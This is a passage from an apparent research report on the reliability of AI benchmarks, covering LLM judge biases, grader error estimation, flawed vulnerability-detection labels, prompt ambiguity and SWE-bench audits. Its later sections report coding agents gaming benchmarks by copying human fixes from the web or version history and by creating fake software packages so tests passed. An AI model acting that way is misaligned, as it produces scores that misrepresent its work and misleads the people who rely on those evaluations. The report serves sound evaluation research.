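Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three collections of answers. On MT-Bench, where people had compared answers to open-ended questions, most judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that seems to explain only part of it. If the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The agreement percentages leave out pairs that people considered tied, so difficulty recognising ties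 probably explains much of the rest.

Validating a judge model on one type of task may not show how well it will do on another. On MT-Bench, which uses open-ended questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar kappas, 0.49 and 0.47. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer, their kappas were 0.88 and 0.28.

#### Order, length and a judge's own answers

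A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a study of judges in several languages, found that they preferred the first answer on average in every language and on every criterion. But *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared each judge's verdicts before and after swapping two summaries, found that some models strongly preferred the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs, and on 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. In the MT-Bench comparison, the same model had only a small position bias, so the effect depends on the task as well as the judge.

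Repeating the test in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge that Norman and colleagues tested, with a repeatability of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the largest position bias, with the favoured position winning about 69% of the time when each pair appeared in both orders. The usual fix is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same, which doubles the number of runs.

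Newer models may be less prone to this bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that reason before answering were almost immune to it, although it tested them on multiple-choice questions and sets of documents rather than grading. Norman and colleagues switched off this reasoning, so their figures may overstate the bias of such models in normal use.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between two answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people considered two answers equally good but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. Both results can be true, because a small preference for longer text may hardly matter when one answer is clearly better but can decide a close comparison. This could affect comparisons between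 leading models, whose answers are often about equally good.

Judges may also favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines this bias as a judge's systematic tendency to rate its own output too high or too low. The bias is hard to measure because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. To separate bias from quality, researchers need independent ratings of the same answers. A benchmark can reduce the risk by using judges from several developers.

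Replacing a judge can change the scores even when the answers stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and releases of MiniMax's M2 as judges. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next one gave a robust improvement. Stronger judges had less position and length bias, but still had some. Scores from before and after a change of judge are therefore not directly comparable unless someone regrades the old answers with the new judge.

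#### Judges that reject too much

A judge can be biased towards rejecting answers. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had language models review hardware designs written in code, half of them correct and half faulty. GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the faulty designs, but it rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Its overall accuracy of 69.7% does not show this imbalance.

The researchers then had the model give its reasons before its verdict instead of after. It now rejected only 33.3% of the correct designs, but accepted 10.5% of the faulty ones. Accuracy rose to 77.6%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose, because a benchmark needs both error rates to be low, while a chip manufacturer might prefer many false alarms to one missed fault.

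#### Rubrics

Grading against a list of criteria, as in JobBench and DAYJOB, removes position bias because the judge sees only one answer. It also makes each decision easier for a person to check, since whether a memo recommends delaying a report is clearer than whether the memo is "good". The judge in DAYJOB can also open the files an agent produced and recalculate their figures.

*ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, uses narrow criteria of this kind for 90 of its 100 tasks. Its judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with people on 89.9% of the decisions they checked, with a kappa of 0.75. That is much better than the results on MT-Bench, but the tasks and models differ too, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement.

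A rubric can make an unclear standard look precise while its criteria still leave room for interpretation. Baltes and colleagues describe a study in which Llama 2 assessed whether software requirements met a stated quality, such as being unambiguous. It agreed moderately with experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones. They also cite research in which models did badly on labelling tasks where people often disagreed.

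### How to measure a grader's errors

Researchers can measure a grader's errors by having experts grade a sample of the same answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. *ShellBench* did this with human annotators, using their majority label, or in some cases a single label, for each of 278 decisions.

| | People passed it | People failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 186 | 12 | 198 |
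| Judge failed it | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 202 | 76 | 278 |

The judge passed 12 of 76 wrong answers (16%) and failed 16 of 202 correct ones (8%). If these were simple random samples, the margins of error would be about 8 and 4 percentage points. The judge was therefore twice as likely to make a mistake on a wrong answer as on a correct one, a difference that the overall agreement of 89.9% doesn't show.

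The sample must also reflect the benchmark. *ShellBench* selected decisions partly by the judge's verdict, which ensures enough failures to study but can distort both error rates. In the sample, 6% of the judge's passes and 20% of its fails were wrong. If these shares held for the whole benchmark, but the judge passed 90% of all decisions instead of the sample's 71%, it would wrongly pass about 55 out of 1,000 decisions and correctly fail 80. It would then pass 55 of the 135 decisions that should fail, a false-pass rate of about 41%, while its false-fail rate would be only about 2%. Researchers who sample this way have to weight each group by its share of the whole benchmark.

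*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) uses the same correction. An expert reviewed 100 medical claims that an automated checker had accepted and found 5 errors. The sample overrepresented claims that a second judge had disputed, and 27.3% of those were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others. After weighting to correct for this, the estimated error rate among all 14,274 accepted claims was 3.2%, with a likely range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

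Disputed claims are thus a good place to look for mistakes, but a sample of only disputed claims would greatly exaggerate how common mistakes are. The cardiology review also covered only accepted claims, so it shows how far to trust the checker when it accepts a claim, but not how many correct claims it rejected.

An average can hide a judge's errors when they are concentrated in one type of question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, LLM judges rejected 62% of a Llama model's confident, correct answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Models trained with these judges then refused to answer 83% of new country questions that the original model reliably answered correctly, compared with 3% for models trained with an answer key. Checking each type of question separately can expose these errors before anyone uses the judge for training.

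Researchers should also measure the judge's errors at the level the benchmark scores. *ShellBench* checks the judge on single criteria, which does not establish how accurately it grades whole tasks. If an answer must meet every criterion, as in DAYJOB, the judge's mistakes accumulate across criteria just as the model's do. If a task has ten criteria and the judge has an independent 8% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, a perfect answer will pass only about 43% of the time.

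Human grades are not a perfect standard either, as the disagreements among GDPval's graders show. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the author graded 30 parts of models' answers by hand and agreed with an LLM judge on 28, for a kappa of 0.89. The author then added a category for answers with an unsupported extra claim and graded 30 new parts. Agreement fell to 18 parts, and kappa fell to 0.45. The author reread the 12 disagreements and found five mistakes of their own, three clear mistakes by the judge and four borderline cases.

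Each round had only 30 parts, so both figures are imprecise, but the drop is too large to ignore. Both disagreements in the first round involved an extra claim, which the old rubric did not cover, but the high kappa gave little indication of how much trouble the new category would cause. Any change to a rubric therefore calls for a new sample, and the experts should settle their disagreements before anyone counts them as the judge's errors.

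## What happens when the prompt does not define the task?

Graders often disagree about an answer because the prompt does not define what a correct answer would be. People blame "the prompt" for three different problems. A task can have several fair readings, so that two careful experts would answer it differently. A score can change when someone alters the wording or layout of a prompt but not its meaning. And a developer can publish a score without the prompt and harness used to produce it, so nobody can repeat the test. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) similarly distinguishes sensitivity to wording from trouble with incomplete instructions. These problems also need different remedies, since rewording a question does not supply missing facts.

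### A function without its callers

Vulnerability detection means finding security flaws in code. In the usual benchmark, the model sees one function and decides whether it is vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) found in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that 88% of 81 papers from leading conferences and journals set the task this way.

A function's code often doesn't show whether it has a security flaw. One item in DiverseVul, a popular vulnerability dataset, is a function that splits data into equal parts and crashes if the number of parts is zero. This is a flaw only if an attacker can get a zero past the code that calls the function. A model that sees only the function can't check that code, so either answer is defensible.

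Two security researchers on Risse's team spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled as vulnerable, 100 from each of three datasets. Only 39 of the functions from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul were the source of a real vulnerability. The researchers could not identify any of these 151 as vulnerable from its own code alone. Most of the vulnerabilities depended on what another function did or on the values that callers passed in. The team also examined 90 functions labelled as secure, and for 82 of them could invent a setting in which the function would be vulnerable.

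Detectors nevertheless scored well on these datasets. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable) with recall R (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on word counts, without the order or structure of the code. Its F1 on BigVul was 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector. On DiverseVul the gap was wider, at 0.11 against 0.48, so that dataset offers fewer shortcuts of this kind. The experiment shows that a high score on BigVul requires no understanding of security, but it doesn't prove that the published detectors relied on shortcuts.

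### Wrong labels

Most of these datasets label a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. But a fix often includes unrelated changes. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a fix to the compression program zstd that changed four functions. One lacked a check on the size of a buffer. The programmers had only added debugging messages to the other three, but BigVul labels all four as vulnerable.

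In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of such labels across datasets, partly using figures from an earlier audit. They also counted the vulnerable functions in the test data that had an exact copy in the training data.

| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that were correct | Test functions copied from training data |
|---|---|---|
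| Devign | 24% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | 25% | 12.7% |
| CVEFixes | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 3.3% |
| PrimeVul | 86–92% | 0% |

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a dataset that labels a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if an expert description of the flaw points to it. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues also removed copies and tested on later code than they trained on, so the drop doesn't show how much each fault contributed.

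The new F1 score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A program that flags every function as vulnerable has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share s of test functions that are vulnerable, so its F1 is 2s / (1 + s). About 3% of the functions in PrimeVul are vulnerable. If the test portion has the same mix, flagging every function would score nearly 6%, which is higher than StarCoder2's score.

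Expert audits of the BigVul dataset have estimated its label accuracy at 25%, 39% and 54%. The samples were small, but the question was also underspecified, and the auditors used different definitions of "vulnerable". The audit by Croft and others, which gave the highest estimate, could accept a function as vulnerable because it called a vulnerable one, whereas Risse's team accepted only the function that contained the flaw.

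More recently, researchers have tried to replace such judgements with tests that run the software. Zhang and Chen had Claude Opus 5.0 rebuild old versions of software and try to trigger the supposed flaw in each of 35,849 functions from BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. It confirmed 57.2% of the labels, rejected 19.0%, left 22.3% undecided and could not run a usable test on 1.5%. Two of the project's researchers reviewed 581 cases without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with at least 90% of the verdicts in every group.

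However, running the code does not settle what "vulnerable" means. The audit's labels differed from those of Risse's team on 21 BigVul functions, 17 of which the audit had confirmed as vulnerable and the team had called secure. The audit counts any real defect, even if it isn't the one the fix addressed.

With the corrected labels, five existing detectors lost between 4 and 27 points of F1 on BigVul and between 5 and 9 on DiverseVul. None of them was retrained, but on BigVul, Zhang and Chen used the new labels to reset the threshold at which three of the detectors flag a function. Part of the drop in F1 occurs because removing vulnerable functions from a test lowers precision even for a detector that is just as good as before. The rest is consistent with the detectors having learned to reproduce the faulty labels. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*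 (2026) makes the same point about a related dataset with about 80% correct labels, where a model can improve beyond a certain score only by repeating the labeling errors.

Runnable evidence of vulnerabilities is scarce because it takes a lot of work to produce. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* that 78.9% of publicly listed vulnerabilities have no public demonstration of an attack. One benchmark started from 448 vulnerabilities and ended with 23 working attacks.

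### Pairs of functions, and more context

PrimeVul also introduced paired items, in which a model judges a vulnerable function and its repaired version separately and gets credit only if it flags the first and clears the second. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested seven models on six sets of pairs. On the largest set, GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and judged only 11% of pairs correctly. Its F1 was still 0.67, the same as a program that flags every function would get when half of them are vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower F1, 0.63, but judged 18% of pairs correctly.

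Across all 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions of the code as vulnerable. Its correlation with the share of correct pairs was only 0.16. A model can therefore get a high F1 by often answering "vulnerable", even if it can't tell the two versions apart.

Most of the models got fewer than 25% of pairs right, the score expected from tossing a coin for each function, because they tend to give the vulnerable and repaired versions the same verdict. Missing context may explain some of this, but probably not all of it. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six smaller models, and it ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one in about 81% of pairs. The text therefore contains a usable signal, though the classifier may be recognising the kind of code that repairs add rather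 than the flaw itself.

Several recent benchmarks supply more of the program. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 138 vulnerable functions. It found that 72% required evidence from elsewhere in the program, whereas Risse's team had put the figure at 100%. The model had a summary of the confirmed defect, which may have made some flaws more obvious than they would be to a detector.

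In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 0.99 from the function alone, and adding related functions did not help. This seems to contradict both earlier findings, but it can't show that context is unnecessary. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 1.

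The task is hard even with context. *AutoTrace* (2026) gave models the type of weakness, the critical variable and the path through the code, and the best model was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the supplied paths may have been wrong. Where experts had also marked the point at which the flaw takes effect, the benchmark's choice of function matched theirs in only 65% of cases.

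Some vulnerabilities can't be identified from any amount of code. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Mono* that 16.7% of the vulnerabilities in the MegaVul dataset are of this kind. In one of their examples, a program gave each service account a placeholder email address. The code was valid but broke a rule that the developers had not written down, so no reader could find the flaw without first learning the rule.

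In *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives the whole program and a description of the vulnerability, and has to locate where an attacker gets in, where the damage happens and the path between them. This removes most of the ambiguity in the question, but it also measures something different from the older benchmarks, because the agent is told that there is a flaw and what kind it is.

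### Questions with several correct answers

Ordinary questions can also be ambiguous. "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" has at least three correct answers: Spain in women's football, South Africa in men's rugby and Australia in men's cricket. If the answer key lists only Spain, the grader marks "South Africa" wrong, even if the model would give all three winners correctly when asked about each sport by name.

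*How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) illustrates how accepting only one answer per question can lower a score. Its agent had to name the type of weakness behind each of 100 known vulnerabilities, using a standard catalogue whose categories overlap. The agent matched the answer key on 85% of them, and its score rose to 92% when the grader allowed for ambiguous cases. Exact matching would have counted those seven additional defensible answers as errors.

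Benchmark designers can fix the World Cup question by naming the sport, which makes it a test of knowledge, or by giving credit for pointing out the ambiguity, which makes it a test of whether the model recognizes that information is missing. If they do neither, the score reflects both knowledge and luck in guessing what the author meant.

### Wording and layout

Sclar and others (2023) found the 76-point shift in accuracy mentioned at the start of this report by varying only the format of the prompt. It was the largest gap they found. *POSIX* (2024) describes the measure behind such figures as the difference between a model's best and worst average score over many templates. This difference tends to grow as researchers try more templates, so it is a poor guide to what a user would normally see.

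Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the variation in scores between prompts comes from the grader. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The grader in that test compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer options instead of checking its written answer. Changing the option labels from letters to numbers can distort those probabilities even if the model would have written the right answer.

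When an LLM judge read the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four open models also became far more stable, as the average correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. An LLM judge isn't always necessary, since on the MATH benchmark a program that recognises equivalent expressions was nearly as consistent.

In their data, results on single questions varied more than total scores. Human graders checked answers to 300 questions under all 12 prompts, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 52%. The models always output their most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Total scores stay steady because a new prompt makes some answers wrong and corrects others. An average over a whole benchmark can therefore be reliable even if a claim that a model "can solve"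 a particular question is not.

Results on more recent models are mixed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tried three kinds of prompt on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test and found no significant effect on the scores of any of the eight models tested. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each varied by no more than two points across the prompts. But leading models answered 97–99% of these questions correctly, which leaves little room for scores to change.

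*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that the prompt had a large effect on other legal tasks. With the standard prompt, which includes worked examples, GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five tasks where two Claude models each scored above 87%. On one task it answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only about half. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" to 45.5% and its performance recovered. Someone who saw only the first scores would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was poor at reading contracts.

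No single format suits every model. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), models calculated the flow of electricity through a small grid. One change of format raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%. Giving all models the same prompt may therefore still favour one of them.

### Prompts and harnesses that nobody can check

Outsiders can't tell whether the prompt or the harness affected a score if the developer doesn't publish them. On the 31 hardest vulnerabilities in VulnGym, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found seven (22.6%) with the agent software OpenHands and three (9.7%) with Claude Code, while GLM-5.2 found two (6.5%) with OpenHands and four (12.9%) with Claude Code. These counts are so small that chance may account for much of the reversal, but readers of a table that listed only the models wouldn't know that the harness might have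 affected the scores.

Even a limit on answer length can matter. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that GPT-5.2 gave no verdict on 19.3% of its attempts when they allowed it 1,024 tokens, the limit in PrimeVul's published settings. With 32,768 tokens, it always gave one. Many of the additional verdicts were wrong, so the share of correct pairs rose by only about two points, which is within the margin of error.

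Publishing some of a study's materials is not enough to make it reproducible. Baltes and colleagues cite an attempt to repeat 18 software studies that used OpenAI models and had released their code or data. Only five of the releases were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

### When unclear prompts raise a score

A lenient grader can make an ambiguous question easy. Suppose that each question has two fair readings and that a model knows the answer to each reading 60% of the time, independently. If the grader accepts a correct answer to either reading, the model can give both answers and pass whenever at least one is right, which gives it a score of 1 − 0.4², or 84%. It is fair to accept either reading when the question allows both, but not to accept a list of guesses.

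A developer can also raise a score by trying several prompts and reporting the best. Suppose that ten prompts are equally good and that their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected value of the best score is

μ + e(k) × σ,

where e(k) is the expected largest value among k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, e(10) is about 1.54. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the best prompt should come out about 4.6 points above the average, so a model that deserves 60% would get 64.6%.

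| Prompts tried | Expected gain if σ is 3 points | Expected gain if σ is 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 0.9 |

The last column uses the half-point spread that Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma-2 with an LLM judge. With a spread that small, choosing the best prompt hardly matters. With a rigid grader or a prompt-sensitive model, the choice of prompt can decide a close comparison, especially if the developer tunes the prompt for its own model and gives competitors a standard one.

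If the prompts are equally good, the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one disappears on a new set of questions. If one prompt suits the model better, part of the gain is real, but only for people who use that prompt. Developers can separate the real gain from chance by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

Nobody knows how often developers pick the best of several prompts, because the discarded results stay private. There is evidence of a similar practice with models. Kearns cites a 2025 study by Singh and others, which found that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes.

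### When unclear prompts lower a score

Conversely, a grader can fail correct work when it requires something the prompt left out, as with the missing file path in Terminal-Bench or the SWE-bench tasks whose tests require unstated details. Open-ended searches are especially prone to this error. Each item in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) targets one known flaw. A tool that finds a different, genuine flaw in the same program gets no credit, because the benchmark cannot check it.

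Format rules can lower some models' scores but not others', even when the prompt states the rules. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory procedures, gives zero to any answer in the wrong format. This affected 12.1% of GLM 5.2's answers and 4.2% of Kimi K3's, but none from Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of those answers may have been wrong anyway, so these percentages are upper limits on how much the rule lowered the scores. Following a format is a useful skill, but a benchmark of laboratory work should report it separately.

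### Repairing prompts

The most direct solution is to write down what a correct answer must satisfy before collecting any items. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark in which agents examine code changes that introduced vulnerabilities. Each item had to involve a publicly listed vulnerability with a known fix. The change had to be the true origin of the flaw, not just the last edit to the same lines. It also had to alter the vulnerable code in substance, and an attacker had to be able to reach the flaw at that point. Only 111 of 307 candidates passed, and many of the rejected ones came from existing datasets. This shows how many unsuitable items a vague definition lets in, but the researchers didn't test the models on the rejected items, so we don't know how much those would have changed the scores.

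Grading criteria help a model only if the prompt states them. If the tests require a certain file name, for example, the prompt has to include it. Authors tend to miss such gaps because they already know what they meant, so a second expert should try to solve each item from the prompt alone. GSM1k, the set of new school problems, used this check and discarded about a third of its drafts. The check is expensive for longer tasks, but reviewing a task without solving it is less reliable, and some unclear tasks remained in GDPval after review.

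Li, Jiang and colleagues used a model, GPT-5.5, as the second solver and gave it each code change without the name or description of the vulnerability. It identified the flaw in 27.0% of its attempts from the change alone and in 75.1% when it was also given the surrounding code that annotators had marked as relevant. This is strong evidence that the surrounding code supplies information the change lacks. The remaining failures are harder to interpret, because a solver can fail on an item that is clear but difficult, though a human expert could at least explain whether the item was unclear or just difficult.

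The remedy for sensitivity to wording is to use many prompts and report the average and spread of the results, which Sclar and others recommended, according to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026). A dozen prompts may be enough, since Hua and colleagues got much the same results on ARC-Challenge from 12 prompts as from more than 100. But 12 prompts still take 12 times as much computation as one, and rewording a question doesn't add information it lacks. For example, paraphrases of "Is this function vulnerable?" still leave out the code that calls the function.

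One remedy is to let the model request the missing information. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to request related code, such as a function's callers, before giving its verdict. It judged 37.8% of PrimeVul pairs correctly, compared with 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the leading models they tried. The comparison favors the small model, which was trained on this task. Access to related code was not enough by itself. An earlier agent that could also look up callers got only about 5% of pairs right, and a version of the small model rewarded only for correct verdicts got 27.7%. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, JITVUL, agents that fetched related code did better on pairs than models without that code, but often had a lower F1.

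These models were looking up existing code. Benchmarks that let a model ask a person what they want are harder to build, because someone has to answer, and answers that vary from run to run make scores harder to compare. An easier option is to let the model state its assumptions. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) has models report the conditions under which a function would be vulnerable instead of answering yes or no. For the function that splits data into equal parts, a model would report that it crashes if a caller can pass zero. That answer is correct whatever the rest of the program does, and a grader can check it against the known flaw.

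## Do these faults always raise scores, and do they change the ranking of models?

Unclear prompts and weak graders can each raise or lower a score. The net effect depends on how common each fault is, so measuring it requires counting all the faults in one benchmark. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for SWE-bench, in which models repair existing software.

The model gets a problem report and the program as it was before a programmer fixed it. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old program and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old program and should still pass, to show that the fix broke nothing else. Many of the faults arise because programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, not every possible one.

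### What the audits found

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), an early audit now of historical interest, examined only fixes that had passed all the tests. For 82 of these 251 GPT-4 fixes (33%), the problem report or the comments below it already contained the solution. Another 78 (31%) were wrong, incomplete or in a different part of the program from the human fix. Excluding both groups left 91 fixes and lowered the share of solved items from 12.47% to 3.97%.

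Part of that drop comes from how Aleithan and colleagues counted. The starting score of 12.47% includes 35 fixes whose logs did not confirm that they had passed, and without these it is 10.9%. They also counted every item with a leaked solution as a failure, although GPT-4 might have solved some of them without the hint. They did not check the fixes that the tests had rejected, so they could not find any that were rejected wrongly.

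OpenAI had tried to remove unfair items earlier that year. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 items, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it published a new audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), of the 138 items (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and 59.4% were flawed, or about 82 items (16% of the whole benchmark). Because the audit covered only items that a model often failed, it was likely to find mostly false fails.

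The same audit tested for leakage. GPT-5 had 15 turns per item to elicit details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some items, all three models could recall the human fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini did so when given only the item's identification number. These examples prove that some items had leaked, but they don't show how many points the leaks added. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

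Five months later it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter, which flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. In two separate reviews that followed, AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). So even experts with a shared list of faults can disagree about whether a task is fair.

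The benchmark's developers have since repaired it in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), revising 391 tasks and dropping 89. Together these are 66% of the original set, but that does not mean 66% of the old results were wrong. More than 200 of the repairs changed only the grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of all the program's tests. When the developers rewrote an instruction, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone.

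### More of the flaws lower scores

The SWE-Bench Pro repairs show which way the flaws push scores. The table counts each task once, under its main fault.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or dropped | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or test environment | 247 | Lowers them |
| Requirement missing from the instruction | 141 | Lowers them |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 15 | Lowers them |
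| Tests too weak | 34 | Raises them |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 22 | Raises them |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

Faults that reject correct work outnumber those that make a task too easy by 403 to 56. One task, involving a program that lists the applications on a Mac, omitted a requirement. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests required "Sample", but two models followed the instruction and reported "Sample.app". After the engineers added a sentence about removing ".app", all five systems in the comparison solved the task. Weak tests made another task, about storing data for faster access, too easy. They checked only the error cases, so a version that never stored anything could pass.

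OpenAI sorted the flaws it found into four kinds, and three of them cause false fails: tests that are too strict, prompts that omit requirements and prompts that mislead. Only low-coverage tests, which check too little, cause false passes. The AI agents labelled this the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. Both figures are well below the total share of broken tasks, but false passes may be undercounted because an incomplete fix that passes looks like a success and so attracts less attention than a strong model's failure.

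The number of flawed tasks doesn't measure how often the grader is wrong, because the grader can still mark many answers to a flawed task correctly. Datacurve, a startup with a rival benchmark, tried to measure the errors directly. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company ran 10 model configurations three times each on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and had an LLM judge check the results. The judge found that the benchmark's tests wrongly accepted 8.5% of the results and wrongly rejected 24%, so about a third of the verdicts were wrong.

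The first two figures add up to a third only if both are shares of all attempts. VentureBeat presents them as error rates among wrong and correct answers, but that would put the overall error rate between 8.5% and 24%. If they are shares of all attempts, grading errors lowered the average score by 15.5 percentage points. The true effect could be quite different, because there were only 30 tasks and the judge also makes mistakes.

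### Leakage can supply what the prompt leaves out

Leakage can help a model pass tests whose requirements are unclear from the prompt. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting, `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly call for. The model's reasoning included information about this setting from the release notes for Django, the program it was repairing. A programmer who had never read those notes could have written a working fix and still failed the tests.

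A rough calculation suggests that this matters on SWE-Bench Pro too. Excluding those with low-coverage tests, 23% to 25% of tasks had flaws that could cause correct work to be rejected. If those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 77%. OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3%, so models must have passed some of them. They may have guessed the missing requirements, inferred them from nearby code, recalled them from training data, or looked them up.

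In June 2026, Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, tested how much looking up fixes contributed to scores. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how an AI auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 57% of them, the model found the human fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the program's version history, which the test environment still contained. The model used one of these shortcuts, or a similar one, in 63% of its successful attempts.

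Cursor then removed the version history and blocked internet access except to sites that distribute software packages. The table shows how many points each model lost on SWE-Bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Model | Drop on SWE-Bench Pro | Drop on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 14.1 (from 87.1% to 73.0%) | 9.1 |
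| Composer 2.5 | 20.7 (from 74.7% to 54.0%) | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points without the stored fixes, so it could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks on its own. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks, but still solved 237 of them (68%) when GitHub was blocked.

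Even the 14-point drop may overstate how much Opus 4.8 depended on copying. A copied fix always meets the hidden requirements because the tests were written for it, but an equally good one the model wrote itself may not. Some of the lost points could therefore come from good fixes that the tests wrongly rejected. The V2 results fit this explanation, since 11 systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4% with the tasks repaired and the internet blocked. But several of these systems are newer than Opus 4.8, so better models account for some of the difference.

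Blocking the internet also led to a new kind of false pass. Some agents that couldn't download a software package they needed made a fake one. The grader ran in the same environment, where the fake package was still present, so the tests passed even though the submitted fix didn't include it. Dan and colleagues now grade each fix in a fresh copy of the environment, where fixes that relied on a fake package fail.

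### Correcting a score for grading errors

If a grader's error rates are known, a reader can estimate the share of items that a model really answered correctly. The earlier formula for a score s was p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f, where f is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and g the share of correct answers that it rejects. Solving it for p, the share of correct answers, gives

p = (s − f) / (1 − f − g).

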